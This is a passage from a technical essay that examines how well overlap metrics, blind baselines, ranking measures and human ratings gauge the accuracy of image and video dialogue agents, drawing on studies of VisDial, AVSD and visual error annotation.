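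Fine-tuning can teach a model to phrase an answer like the reference without getting the fact right. When asked how long the man spends cleaning the TV, the frozen model replied that he takes a long time because he is so meticulous, while the fine-tuned model said about 1 minute and 20 seconds. The raters marked both replies incorrect, but the fine-tuned model's reply shares the words "about" and "seconds" with the reference, "About 15 seconds". In other cases fine-tuning improved the content too. When the man tries to sit on a chair and slides off, the fine-tuned model replied "He falls over onto his hands and knees", which the raters marked correct. The frozen model said he walks back to the kitchen afterwards, and its reply was rated 2. A rise in BLEU after fine-tuning can therefore reflect better wording, better answers or both, and the score alone doesn't show which.

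This may also explain why every overlap metric agreed better with the raters on the fine-tuned replies. Once an agent writes like the references, more of the mismatched words are mistakes rather than harmless paraphrases. If so, a correlation measured on a fine-tuned agent overstates how well the metric would agree with raters on a general model used without fine-tuning.

Comparing one model's scores at different frame counts keeps the phrasing roughly constant. When Gemini received 16 frames instead of 8, VDEval rose from 34.4 to 37.8, but BLEU fell from 1.9 to 1.8. This seems to count against BLEU, but the two metrics moved in the same direction for the other models. With more frames, GPT-4o improved on both, and both versions of VideoLLaMA2 got worse on both.

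### Would more reference answers solve the problem?

The main defence of overlap metrics is that researchers have used them with too few references. *Investigating Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems With Human Generated Multiple References* (Gupta, Mehri and colleagues, 2019) tested this on DailyDialog, a set of text-only everyday conversations. Crowd workers wrote four more replies for each of 6,740 points in the conversations, and a metric then compared an agent's reply with the closest of the five references.

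In one example, a restaurant customer asks for the check and the agent answers "sure, i'll grab it and be right with you". Raters gave this reply a 5, but its BLEU-2 score was 0.03 against the original reference, "ok, how was everything?". Adding the extra references, which include "i'll get it right away", raised the score to 0.33.

Over 500 rated replies, Spearman correlations with people changed as follows.

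| Metric | One reference | Five references |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-2 | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| METEOR | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.07 | 0.22 |

Extra references also improved the ranking of human-written replies. With one reference, these replies scored lower on BLEU-2 than those of three of the four dialogue systems, but with several they scored clearly highest. The defence therefore has some merit, but agreement of 0.22 is still low. Agreement rose steeply up to three to five references, then slowly, and stopped rising at around eight.

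If a metric uses only the closest reference, adding references can raise a reply's score but never lower it, even when the reply misdescribes the image. The false reply from the previous section, "the woman is holding a blue umbrella", therefore keeps its ROUGE-L of 0.86 however many true references are added. Adding the reference "she has a red umbrella" raises the score of the true reply, "she has a red one", from 0.33 to 0.80, which is still lower than the false reply's score. The true reply would score higher only if a reference had almost exactly the same wording.

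VisDial made it possible to test image dialogue with many reference answers per question. For one question per image in a subset of the data, four or five annotators marked which of the 100 candidate answers were valid. Massiceti and colleagues combined the original answer with every answer that at least one annotator accepted. The resulting reference sets average 12.8 answers, more than the number at which Gupta and colleagues stopped seeing gains.

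For the rest of the dataset, they built the sets automatically. They used canonical correlation analysis, a statistical method, to learn which questions and answers tend to go together, and selected the candidates closest to the original answer. The method uses only text, so a set can include an answer that resembles the original but is false of the image. Crowd workers who could see the image kept 71% of the answers in the automatic sets and 81% of those in the sets based on annotators' choices.

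Massiceti and colleagues then scored several agents against the annotators' sets. One was a blind baseline that received only the question, found similar questions in the training data, and reused one of their answers.

| Agent | METEOR |
|---|---|
| Question only | 0.27 |
| HREA, with image and history | 0.48 |
| RVA, with image and history | 0.53 |
| HCIAE, with image and history | 0.68 |
| HREA, with beam search | 0.71 |

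The baseline without an image came last, as one would hope. However, the biggest increase in the table came from beam search, a way of choosing words in which the agent keeps several partial answers and ends with the one to which it assigns the highest overall probability. Beam search raised METEOR by 0.23 with the same image, network and training, slightly more than the gap of 0.21 between HREA and the baseline without an image.

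Some of that rise may be real, because an agent's most probable answer is more likely to be right than a less probable one, but it is hard to know how much. Another measure in the same study, the cosine similarity between averaged word vectors, fell from 0.51 to 0.50. Massiceti and colleagues chose METEOR and CIDEr for their record in image captioning. They make a case for fairer references, but they didn't have people grade the agents' answers, so their study doesn't measure whether the resulting scores agree with people's judgements.

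For 20.69% of the questions in the validation subset and 9.01% in the training subset, the annotators gave the original answer a relevance of zero, meaning that none of them considered it valid. Consensus on the alternatives was also poor. For 18% of the validation questions and 47% of the training questions, no candidate had every annotator's approval.

An agent that reproduced one of those rejected answers word for word would get a perfect overlap score. Larger reference sets don't fix this, because Massiceti and colleagues kept the original answer in the set even if annotators rejected it. Including every answer that at least one annotator accepts can also put contradictory answers in the set. If four annotators think the answer to a question is "yes" and one thinks it is "no", an agent can match a reference with either.

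### Names, sentences and long descriptions

How well overlap works also depends on how much of a reply consists of the visual fact itself. Names suit overlap metrics because two different names seldom share words. *CUS-QA* (Libovický, Helcl and colleagues, 2025) contains single questions about photographs from Czech, Slovak and Ukrainian Wikipedia, such as which cave or singer a picture shows, and most answers are short noun phrases. Annotators were given the reference answer and judged whether each model's answer was correct.

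For single answers, ROUGE-L had a correlation of 0.37 with those judgements, while a language model acting as judge reached 0.81. When Libovický and colleagues ranked whole models instead, the correlations were 0.76 and 1.00. Averaging over many answers usually raises correlations in this way, though these two figures rest on only a handful of models. ROUGE-L was a poor guide to any particular answer, even here, where a wrong answer should have little overlap with the right one.

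Results for image captions vary widely. On two datasets, *VCRScore* (2025) reports Spearman correlations with people's judgements of 0.17 and 0.22 for BLEU, and 0.36 and 0.52 for CIDEr. In *GroundCap* (2025), all correlations were between −0.20 and 0.20, and METEOR had a correlation of −0.20 with ratings of how accurately a caption described the image. Results may differ partly because some datasets contain more plainly bad captions, and so more pairs that are easy to judge.

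Current models produce fewer easy pairs. In *Similar Scores, Opposite Failures*, Khedia, Jaiswal and colleagues (2026) had six current models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.8-Max, describe 196 short video clips. Annotators watched each clip, accepted 752 of the descriptions, and rejected and corrected 392. Each description's references were the other models' accepted or corrected descriptions of the same clip, so most descriptions had several references.

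BLEU-4 did not distinguish accepted descriptions from rejected ones, with average scores of 0.358 and 0.355. A randomly chosen accepted description would outscore a randomly chosen rejected one 51% of the time, where chance is 50%. A tf-idf measure similar to CIDEr reached 53%, about the same as always picking the shorter text.

The annotators' corrections help explain the disagreement. Descriptions were about 85 words long, and annotators typically kept more than 90% of the words. In about a third of the rejected descriptions, they changed fewer than six words. Describing a camera pan as movement by the subject, for example, is a serious error that can involve very few words, and ordinary variation in the other eighty easily hides its effect on the score. Some of the disagreement may also be noise in the verdicts, because Khedia and colleagues didn't have a second person judge each description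 independently. A judge with access to the video did only a little better, at 56%.

Rankings of whole models were also biased toward familiar phrasing, as in VDAct. Qwen3.8-27B came third of six on BLEU-4 but last with the annotators, who accepted only 54% of its descriptions. It ranked higher on BLEU-4 partly because the references included text from Qwen3.8-Max, a larger model from the same family. When Khedia and colleagues scored every model against three references from other developers' models, Qwen3.8-27B dropped to fourth, still ahead of two models that the annotators preferred.

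## How well can an agent score without seeing the image or video?

Running a blind baseline is a cheaper way to test a metric than paying people to grade hundreds of replies and comparing their grades with the metric's scores. Researchers run an agent without the image or video, so any score it gets must come from other information. If agents given that input score only a little higher, a high score is weak evidence that an agent uses it.

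Most of the agents below date from 2016 to 2021 and were small networks trained for this one task. They are obsolete, but *Grounding is All You Need?* (2024) still compares AVSD agents using the same four overlap metrics.

### The text-only agent that won

The eighth Dialog System Technology Challenge let teams enter agents that used only text, and one of these received the highest human rating among 27 entries from 12 teams. Li, Li and colleagues built it by further training GPT-2, a language model, on AVSD conversations (*Bridging Text and Video*, 2020). They also entered a version that received the video.

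| Source of the replies | CIDEr | Human rating (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Organisers' baseline, with video | 0.651 | 2.885 |
| Li and colleagues, text and video | 1.226 | 3.895 |
| Li and colleagues, text only | 1.231 | 3.934 |
| People | – | 4.000 |

The version with the video did slightly worse on both measures. The gap of 0.039 in the human ratings is probably noise, because two equally good agents would often differ by that much over 1,710 replies if single ratings vary by about a point around their mean. In this table, the video made no measurable difference. Yoshino and colleagues report that in the seventh challenge, a year earlier, the best agent was rated 3.491 and human answers 3.938. The gap between the best agent and people shrank from 0.45 to 0.07 in a year, and the later of the two agents had no video.

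That is less damaging to the metrics than it sounds, because the text included a caption and a summary of the video, both written by people. The caption was a script from Charades, the dataset that the AVSD clips come from, for which some crowd workers wrote short scenes and others filmed themselves acting them out. The questioner wrote the summary at the end of the conversation. Since the questioner had seen only three still frames, most of what the summary says about the action had to come from the ten answers. When the organisers later put one of the questions to an agent, its input could therefore include a summary written after a person had already answered that question.

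In one conversation from Li and colleagues, the last question is what the person is doing. The human reference answer is "she is standing on a stool doing something with the ceiling light". The summary already describes the woman as "standing on a stool and fixing something", and the caption describes her as "doing something with the ceiling light". An agent could put the answer together almost word for word from these two texts.

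Alamri and colleagues measured how informative the questioners' summaries were. They had four other workers watch each video and summarise it, then scored one of these summaries and the questioner's summary against the other three. The viewer's summary got a METEOR score of 0.223 and the questioner's got 0.191. They concluded that the questioners understood the scene about as well as people who had watched it. The CIDEr scores suggest a larger gap, 0.429 for the viewer and 0.297 for the questioner, so some detail was missing. Even so, a text-only agent with the questioner's summary had much of the information that a viewer would have, so its success doesn't show that the questions can be answered without any visual information.

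### What moved the score

Li and colleagues tested many variants of their agent on the seventh challenge's test set, so readers can compare the effect of the video with that of other changes.

| Change | CIDEr before | CIDEr after |
|---|---|---|
| Add the video | 1.261 | 1.282 |
| Add the video and train the agent to predict video features | 1.261 | 1.308 |
| Include one earlier question and answer instead of none | 1.182 | 1.305 |
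| Remove the caption and summary but keep the video | 1.282 | 1.052 |
| Use beam search instead of greedy search | 1.217 | 1.308 |
| Use beam search instead of nucleus sampling | 0.955 | 1.308 |

Adding the video raised CIDEr by 0.02 to 0.05. Switching from nucleus sampling, which draws at random from the more probable words, to beam search raised it by 0.35 with the same network, video and text. Beam search also raised METEOR scores on VisDial. Some of the CIDEr gain may come from better answers, but much of it probably reflects how closely the wording follows the references.

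Li and colleagues took the improvement from the video as a sign that their method of video understanding was effective. On the test set of the eighth challenge, however, adding the video lowered CIDEr from 1.231 to 1.226, and the version with extra training reached only 1.240. They also wrote that the agent lacked "a strong ability in extracting information from videos". When they replaced the human caption with one the agent wrote from the video, CIDEr was 1.022, lower than the 1.052 it got with no caption.

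Le and Chen (2020) found much the same in *Multimodal Transformer with Pointer Network for the DSTC8 AVSD Challenge*. In the eighth challenge, their text-only agent had a CIDEr of 1.108, and seven versions with video, audio or both scored between 1.087 and 1.113. A pointer network helped their agent by letting it copy words directly from its input. On the earlier test set, copying from the summary and the question raised CIDEr from 1.120 to 1.189, while copying from the dialogue history instead lowered it to 1.061. Copying from the summary makes sense if the summary contains the answer, but a deployed agent would have no summary.

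### Taking the captions away

How much can an agent score from the question alone? Schwartz, Schwing and Hazan (2019), in *A Simple Baseline for Audio-Visual Scene-Aware Dialog*, trained a network that received nothing else. On 733 conversations it had a CIDEr of 0.815, higher than the 0.766 of an earlier baseline that also received the video, the sound and the dialogue history. (They used a different test set, so these figures aren't comparable with those above.)

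Schwartz and colleagues suggest several reasons why an agent can score well without seeing the video. People often asked how many people were in the video, and the answer was usually one. They also asked whether the scene was indoors, and Charades consists of indoor scenes. Some questions contained their own answer, such as "this person is standing in a kitchen correct?", which was answered "yes he is in the kitchen". Schwartz and colleagues also think the metrics reward correct sentence structure more than correct answers.

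Adding inputs to their network did help. The dialogue history raised CIDEr to 0.843, four video frames to 0.869, and sound to 0.874. When the network used attention, a mechanism that emphasizes relevant parts of the input, the frames raised the score more, from 0.861 to 0.908. But three standard ways of setting the network's initial weights gave scores of 0.848, 0.877 and 0.913, a spread larger than the gain from the frames. A network with a single frame reached 0.919, against 0.941 for the best one with four, and so small a gap is odd for a dataset meant to test understanding of events over time.

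Le, Chen and Hoi (2021), in *C^3*, trained an existing AVSD agent without captions, then removed other inputs only when testing it. They selected test questions that should be hard for a blind agent. Each reference answer had to mention an action that they could locate in the video and a person or object mentioned earlier in the conversation. The agent's CIDEr was 1.086 on the full validation set and 0.779 on these questions.

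They also masked parts of the video. In one version they hid the moments that showed the action in the reference answer, and in another they hid moments at random.

| CIDEr | Full video | Relevant moments hidden | Random moments hidden | No video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With dialogue history | 0.779 | 0.760 | 0.773 | 0.733 |
| Without dialogue history | 0.724 | 0.708 | 0.710 | 0.693 |

The agent kept 94% of its score without the video. It kept 89% when given only the question, even though the questions were supposed to require both the video and the dialogue history.

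Le and colleagues point out that hiding the relevant moments lowered the score by 0.019, while hiding random ones lowered it by only 0.006, as one would expect if the agent looks in the right place. In the second row, however, the drops are nearly equal, at 0.016 and 0.014. The paper gives no margins of error, and effects this small could easily be due to chance.

The two studies also measure different things. Schwartz and colleagues trained their agent without video, so it could learn to guess as well as possible, and its score shows how much of the metric an agent can earn without seeing. Le and colleagues took the video away from an agent that had been trained with it. The drop in its score shows how much it relied on the video, but part of the drop may come from receiving an input unlike anything in its training. An agent trained without video might therefore have scored higher than 0.733,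 which would make the benefit of seeing the video even smaller on this metric.

### Two explanations for a small drop

If removing the video barely lowers the score, the agent may have made little use of the video. Or the agent may have used the video to give more accurate replies, but the metric barely registered the improvement.

In the earlier umbrella example, if agents phrase every reply exactly like the references, a fall in correct colors from 95% to 78% lowers BLEU-4 from 0.98 to 0.92. This 6% loss is about the same proportion of its score that the agent in the C3 study lost without its video. CIDEr behaves somewhat differently from BLEU, and real replies vary more, but a 6% drop in score is compatible with a good deal of lost accuracy.

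These studies show signs of both explanations. In an example from Schwartz and colleagues, someone asks for the color of a pillow. Their best agent answered correctly, while the other four they compared, one of them text-only, answered white, the most common color for a pillow. The best agent apparently used the video, but gained only one matching word by doing so. In the eighth challenge, however, people rated answers no higher with the video than without it, so there was probably no large improvement that the metric failed to measure. (This assumes that raters notice visual errors, which the next section examines.) The caption and summary already contained so much that the agent had little to gain from the video.

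A simple first check of whether an agent uses the video is to count how many of its replies change when the video is removed. This requires no raters or reference answers, but the agent must choose its words without randomness, for example by beam search. If 95% of the replies stay identical, the agent made little use of the video, and a better metric would not change that conclusion.

If many replies change, people who have watched the video can judge both versions without knowing which is which. If they find, say, 80% of the replies accurate with the video and 50% without it, while CIDEr falls by 6%, the metric is at fault. If they find 62% and 60% accurate, the video changed the wording but hardly improved the content. The questions may still be the problem, because a blind agent can correctly guess that there is one person in the room. Repeating the comparison on questions that the blind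 agent gets wrong would help show whether the agent can use the video when guessing fails. None of the AVSD studies above reports these checks, so it is unclear how much of each small drop is due to the agent and how much to the metric.

### The tenth challenge

In *Audio-Visual Scene-Aware Dialog and Reasoning*, the organisers Shah, Geng and colleagues (2021) observe that some descriptions contained parts of the answers, which made the video unnecessary. They also note that no real user would supply a description. For the tenth challenge they therefore withheld captions and summaries at test time. Agents also had to mark the part of the video that supported each answer.

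Teams could still use the captions for training. Shah and colleagues gave the caption to a teacher network but not to a student network. They trained the student to match the teacher's probability for each possible next word, and they tested only the student. On the new test set, their baseline had a CIDEr of 0.566 and their best system had 0.888.

They also ran the best system on the test set from the seventh challenge, where it scored 1.079 without captions, close to the 1.094 that the challenge's winner had scored with them less than three years earlier. Adjusting settings such as the depth of the network and the length of the dialogue history accounted for about two thirds of the system's improvement over the baseline, raising the score from 0.771 to 0.974. No agent in the comparison ran without the video, so it's unclear how much of the 1.079 required it. The best agent in *Grounding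 is All You Need?* has since scored 1.145 on what appears to be the same test set, still below the 1.261 of Li and colleagues' text-only agent, which had the caption and summary.

People's ratings also stayed high without captions. *Audio Visual Scene-Aware Dialog Generation with Transformer-based Video Representations* (2022) describes an entry to the tenth challenge whose replies people rated close to the human answers. The paper credits a better way of extracting features from the video, and those features scored higher than the previous standard ones on the older test sets. This is better evidence that the agent used the video than the result from the eighth challenge, since the agent could no longer copy from a summary, but it would be more convincing if people had also rated a baseline without access to the video.

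Requiring the agent to mark its evidence looks like a more direct test. Shah and colleagues scored this by dividing the time both the agent and the annotators marked by the total time either marked. If annotators mark seconds 10 to 20 and the agent marks seconds 12 to 24, the overlap is 8 seconds out of 14, or 0.57. Their better method scored 0.521. It used a separate network that received the question, the answer and the video features, and learned from the annotators' marks which segment matched the question and answer.

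Such a network can find the right segment for an answer even if the agent guessed that answer. The other method used the agent's own attention weights, which show which parts of the video the agent weighted most as it produced each word. This is closer to what the agent used, but it scored only 0.361. Even that score is hard to interpret without knowing how long the annotators' segments were, because an agent that always marked the entire clip would score 0.36 if the annotators had marked 36% of it on average.

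### Ranking answers in VisDial

So far every score has depended on shared words. VisDial's ranking task avoids this. Its 100 candidates include the original human answer, answers to similar questions, popular answers and random ones. If $r_i$ is the position of the human answer for question $i$, and there are $N$ questions, then

$$\text{mean rank} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} r_i, \qquad \text{mean reciprocal rank} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} \frac{1}{r_i}$$

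A lower mean rank and a higher mean reciprocal rank are better, but the two metrics can give very different comparisons of the same agents. Suppose one agent ranks the human answer 1st for one question and 31st for another, while a second agent ranks it 16th both times. Both have a mean rank of 16, but their mean reciprocal ranks are 0.52 and 0.06. Occasional very low placements make mean rank much worse, whereas mean reciprocal rank depends almost entirely on how often the human answer comes at or near the top.

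Both measures assume that there is one right answer, although the candidates may include "yes" as well as "yeah". The makers of VisDial later turned the annotators' verdicts described earlier into a third measure, normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG). Let $\text{rel}_j$ be the share of annotators who accepted the candidate in position $j$, and $K$ the number of candidates that at least one of them accepted. Then

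$$\text{DCG} = \sum_{j=1}^{K} \frac{\text{rel}_j}{\log_2(j+1)}, \qquad \text{NDCG} = \frac{\text{DCG of the agent's ranking}}{\text{DCG of the best possible ranking}}$$

For example, suppose the annotators accepted three candidates, with shares of 1, 0.75 and 0.5. If an agent ranks the candidate with a share of 1 first, a wrong answer second and the candidate with a share of 0.5 third, its DCG is 1 + 0 + 0.5/2 = 1.25. The best ranking has a DCG of 1.72, so the agent's NDCG is 1.25/1.72 = 0.73.

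Ranking reduces the influence of wording but doesn't remove it. An agent that writes its own replies ranks the candidates by the probability it assigns to each, so a true answer with unusual phrasing can still rank low. Ranking also doesn't guarantee that an agent needs the image, because the agent can rank many of the random and popular candidates low from the question alone. For example, "white" is a poor answer to "how many dogs are there?" whatever the picture shows.

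### The dispute over a two-second baseline

Massiceti, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Visual Dialogue without Vision or Dialogue*, showed how far this could go. Their method used neither the image nor the dialogue history. It represented each question and each answer by the average of its word vectors, $q$ and $a$, and used canonical correlation analysis to find two matrices, $W_Q$ and $W_A$, that make the transformed vectors of matching questions and answers as strongly correlated as possible. Leaving aside a weighting of the dimensions, it then ranked each candidate by

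$$\text{score}(q, a) = \cos\left(W_Q^{\top} q,\; W_A^{\top} a\right)$$

The method had about 180,000 parameters and took two seconds to train. The neural networks of the time had around 20 million parameters, and one of them took more than two days to train. The method's mean rank, where lower is better, was 16.21. This was better than the 16.79 of a network that used the image and the dialogue history, but worse than the best published figure, 14.23.

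Massiceti and colleagues also tried online demos of two agents that did receive the image. For a picture of a man and a woman sitting on a street in front of a mural, the answers suited the questions but had nothing to do with the picture. "How many cows are there?" got the answer "Three", and "How old is the baby?" got "About 2 years old".

Das and colleagues replied that Massiceti and colleagues had picked the one measure on which their method looked good. The table shows results on the validation set.

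| Method | Input | Mean rank | Mean reciprocal rank | Human answer first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer frequency | none | 26.50 | 0.37 | 24% |
| Nearest neighbour | question | 18.93 | 0.46 | 36% |
| Correlation method | question | 16.21 | 0.30 | 17% |
| Neural network | question | 17.89 | 0.50 | 40% |
| Neural network | question, image | 16.84 | 0.52 | 42% |
| Neural network | question, image, history | 17.07 | 0.52 | 42% |

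The objection is strong. The correlation method ranked the human answer first only 17% of the time, less often than a method that ignores the question and relies on how common each answer is. Its mean rank was good because it seldom placed the human answer very low. Das and colleagues add that the two sides used different image features and word vectors, which makes the comparison less direct. They also note that the original VisDial study had already reported that networks without the image do nearly as well as networks with it.

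That last point supports the novelty of the earlier study, but it also supports the main concern of Massiceti and colleagues. In the table, a network given only the question reaches 97% of the mean reciprocal rank of the same network given the image and history as well. It ranks the human answer first 40% of the time, compared with 42% for the network with all three inputs. This comparison is a better reason to doubt the evaluation than the correlation method is, because the networks differ only in their input. The reply therefore refutes the claim that a trivial method was close to the state of the art, but not the claim that agents could score well on VisDial without the image.

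Massiceti and colleagues replied that they had never claimed to match the best agents on every measure, and that low scores on the other measures don't show that the answers were bad. They looked at questions for which their method had ranked the human answer low. For example, when asked "Does she have long hair?", a person had said "No", which the method ranked 41st. Its top three answers were "No, it is short hair", "Short" and "No it's short". For 87% of questions, an automatic threshold placed the human answer in the group of candidates that correlated well with the question, and they treated the answers in that group as roughly interchangeable.

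The hair example is a fair criticism of measures that accept a single answer, but a method without the image can't determine which answers are interchangeable. When the question was about the color of a bear, the method's top three answers were "White and brown", "Brown and white" and "Brown, black & white", while the person had answered "Floral white". All of these are plausible, but they can't all be true of that bear.

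NDCG gives credit for every answer that annotators accepted, so the correlation method should have scored close to the networks if equivalent wordings were its only problem. Its NDCG was 0.35, while three of the networks with the image and history scored between 0.51 and 0.53, so its answers were worse, not just worded differently. It is unclear how much of that gap is due to the image, because the networks were also better at using the question. The NDCG of a network trained on the question alone would have settled this, but neither side reported it.

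## Can human ratings be trusted to catch visual errors?

Every correlation in the earlier sections measures a metric against human ratings, but rating procedures differ in three ways. First, raters may or may not see the picture, and those who don't can judge only whether a reply is plausible or matches some other text. Second, raters may or may not see a reference answer, which saves time but can mislead them when it is wrong. Third, they may give one overall grade or grade correctness separately.

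The table compares the protocols of the AVSD challenges and VDAct with three others. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), crowdworkers assessed texts written by language models. In *CLSE* (Chuklin, Zhao and Kale, 2022), raters compared a virtual assistant's replies in French, Russian and Marathi with an English original. In *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (Mickus, Savelli and colleagues, 2026), annotators looked for false statements in replies to questions about photographs.

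| Protocol | Raters see the picture | Raters see a reference | What they grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVSD challenges | not stated | not stated | one grade for four qualities |
| VDAct | yes | yes | correctness |
| Hosking and colleagues | text only | no | overall quality, and ten kinds of error |
| Chuklin and colleagues | text only | yes | accuracy and fluency, separately |
| Mickus and colleagues | yes | no | which words are wrong, and how |

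In their overviews of the AVSD challenges, neither Yoshino and colleagues nor Kim and colleagues say whether the raters watched the videos. Yoshino and colleagues state that the people who wrote the extra reference answers watched the video first, but they write only that the raters graded replies "given a dialog context". Kim and colleagues use the same phrase for the following year. If the raters had only the text, they would have passed any wrong answer that fitted the conversation, such as one that called a green pillow white. The text-only agent that came within 0.07 points of people in the eighth challenge may therefore have been accurate or may only have sounded plausible.

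### How an overall grade can hide an error

Suppose raters do see the picture, grade the four qualities that the AVSD raters were told to consider, and average the grades. In this example, the woman's umbrella is again red, and the grades are hypothetical.

| Reply | Correctness | Naturalness | Informativeness | Appropriateness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the woman is holding a blue umbrella" | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
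| "it's red" | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Both replies get a 4, though a separate correctness grade would put them at opposite ends of the scale.

The same arithmetic can reverse a ranking of agents. Suppose agent P always gives short answers like "it's red" and gets 90% of colors right, while agent Q writes full sentences and gets 60% right. A wrong color lowers the correctness grade by four points, and so the average by one. P's mean grade is 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 3 = 3.9, and Q's is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 4 = 4.6. Q ranks higher although it is wrong four times as often. P would come first only if correctness made up more than about 53% of the overall grade.

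People probably don't give it that much weight. In their first experiment, Hosking and colleagues had one group of crowdworkers grade 900 texts from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they liked, and a different group mark whether each text contained any of ten kinds of error. They then fitted a regression to estimate how far each kind of error lowered the overall grade. Refusing to answer lowered it most. Factual errors, and errors that misrepresented the request, had much less effect. (Part of that difference may come from noise. Raters agreed closely about refusals and much less about facts, and a regression tends to underestimate the effect of anything that raters mark unreliably.)

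Splitting the grade into parts helps only if one part measures correctness. The seventh challenge also had a track on text conversations, which graded relevance and interest separately. An agent that always replied "I don't know what you mean" averaged 2.60 for relevance, compared with 2.99 for the best system and 3.61 for people.

### What crowdworkers missed in text

The second experiment by Hosking and colleagues measured how many errors crowdworkers overlook when asked to look for them. Language models summarised news articles, wrote product descriptions and answered how-to questions. Some had hidden instructions to sound authoritative, and others to sound cautious and unsure. Crowdworkers marked errors in 1,500 of the texts, and the authors carefully checked 300 of those for comparison. The table gives the share of texts with an error, excluding refusals.

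| Style | Factual errors, crowdworkers | Factual errors, authors | Request misrepresented, crowdworkers | Request misrepresented, authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |

Crowdworkers reported about a fifth as many factual errors as the authors did in texts generated with no instruction about style, and less than a tenth as many in assertive texts. They also misjudged which style had more errors. They rated cautious texts as three times as likely as assertive ones to contain a factual error, whereas the authors found them half as likely.

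The authors' percentages correspond to only about 12, 14 and 6 texts with factual errors, so the true differences between styles are uncertain. The gap between the authors' percentages and the crowdworkers' is much too wide to be chance, though the authors concede that their own checks are not strictly unbiased.

The crowdworkers had little time, which is one reason they look worse than careful readers would. They earned £0.60 for checking a pair of texts for errors, and median pay across the experiments was just over £13 an hour, which suggests they spent less than three minutes on each pair. In that time they had to read the request and both texts, look for several kinds of error, and check facts on Google or Wikipedia.

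The other is how their marks were combined. Each text had four raters, and the majority decided, with a tie counting as half an error. This method suits questions of taste better than finding errors that most people overlook. If each rater independently notices 30% of errors, it records only 22% of them, close to the share in the first row of the table. Counting every text that at least one rater marked would record 76%. Real errors vary in how easy they are to spot, so the actual shares may differ. Counting every marked text would also produce more false alarms, but someone could recheck those texts.

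Raters also let their general opinion of a text affect their judgement of its facts. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed raters a text that the same model had written for a different request. Raters correctly graded these texts below the other text in the pair more than 97% of the time. But they also marked more factual errors in them, although their instructions were to judge facts regardless of the request. Raters could likewise mark factual errors in a reply about a picture that is true but clumsy.

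Chuklin and colleagues found that raters sometimes gave full marks for accuracy to replies that omitted or added facts. In one case, the English original confirmed a hotel reservation for five people in Amsterdam, with both dates. The French reply included the dates but omitted the city and the number of guests, and all three raters marked it accurate. They did the same when the original was the single word "Satire" and the reply described a satire from a techno album. BLEURT, a trained metric that compares a reply with a reference, scored that reply only 0.11. Chuklin and colleagues suggest that people tolerate such errors when a reply contains many facts, and they recommend using automatic scores alongside human ratings to flag problems.

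The instructions partly explain this, because raters had to mark a reply inaccurate if anything in it contradicted the English text, and a reply that leaves out Amsterdam doesn't contradict it. The two examples don't show how often raters overlook a fact, since the "Satire" reply comes from a list of the French replies that BLEURT scored lowest and the Amsterdam reply is a single illustration. But they are enough to show that the definition of "accuracy" needs to cover omissions and additions.

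### Do people notice false statements about pictures?

Both studies concern text, and claims about pictures could be easier or harder to check. A rater can compare a color with a photograph at a glance but has to search to check a fact about sloe gin. Of the errors in the table above, misrepresenting the request is the most like a visual error, because raters had the request in front of them. Crowdworkers still reported only a third as many of those errors as the authors did. Video is harder to check because the rater has to watch the clip and remember the order of events.

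Mickus and colleagues provide the most direct recent evidence, because they planted the errors themselves. Writers composed 400 replies to questions about photographs, each with one deliberate mistake: something invented, something misdescribed, a misread sign or a wrong count. Translating the replies into the study's other languages brought the total to 1,600. Each mistake had to be discoverable from the image alone, but it could involve a background object. Three annotators checked each of these replies, which were mixed in with 18,400 from five vision-language models.

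Annotators agreed with one another more about the planted errors than about the models' replies, but some still marked no error in replies that contained one. They had the photograph on screen, written definitions, a briefing and the explicit task of finding mistakes, so people asked only how good a reply is would presumably miss more. Mickus and colleagues attribute such disagreement partly to subjectivity. Most of the 1,600 replies were also machine translations, and although people corrected them, a few planted errors may have become less clear.

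People can be accurate when they check one sentence at a time. *HalDec-Bench* (2025), a collection of image captions, rechecked 539 annotated sentences about 100 images and judged 97% of the annotations correct. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show what share of the false sentences annotators caught. If 54 of the sentences contained an error, and all 16 or so wrong annotations were missed errors, annotators would have overlooked about 30% of the false sentences.

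How hard it is to catch errors also depends on the image. Annotators who corrected captions averaging 770 words for *PerceptionRubrics* (2026) had most trouble with blurred edges, complex lighting and largely hidden objects. Checking is easier when the answer is known in advance. *Tone Matters* (2026) asked models about details that were missing or illegible in the image, so annotators could count any specific answer as false. The study used human annotators because fixed keyword rules don't reliably detect invented details.

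The people who most need accurate replies often cannot check them. *It's trained by non-disabled people* (2025) surveyed users of Be My AI and Seeing AI, two apps that describe products from photographs. More than half said they rarely or never verified the descriptions with a sighted person. Even honest satisfaction ratings from such users would therefore miss many visual errors.

### Better procedures and their costs

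The simplest improvement is to ask raters separately whether the reply is true of the picture. *AGIC* (2025), a study of image captions, had people grade correctness apart from completeness and reports moderate to good agreement among the raters. However, it defined correctness as identifying all the prominent objects, so a caption that called a red umbrella blue wouldn't necessarily lose marks. The question also has to cover colors, counts, actions and positions. Asking about errors first can also improve an overall grade. Hosking and colleagues found that quality grades followed the errors more closely when the same crowdworkers marked errors before grading.

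Asking annotators to mark which words are wrong gives more detail. Annotators for *ZINA* (2025) had to select only "blue" if a caption mentioned a blue apple and the apple was another color. Mickus and colleagues asked annotators to mark the fewest characters that would have to change to make the reply correct. Their annotators also had to mark claims that the image could not confirm, such as that an ordinary tropical beach is in Thailand.

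People often agree that a reply is wrong but disagree about which words are wrong. *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (Vázquez, Li et al., 2026), which describes a competition based on the same data, includes a reply about a protest banner. All three annotators marked "smiley" in its description of a yellow smiley face. Two marked a long phrase about mathematical symbols and labelled it "other", while the third marked two fragments of the phrase as misread text. The competition kept these differences as probabilities, so a word that two of the three annotators marked has a two-thirds probability of being wrong.

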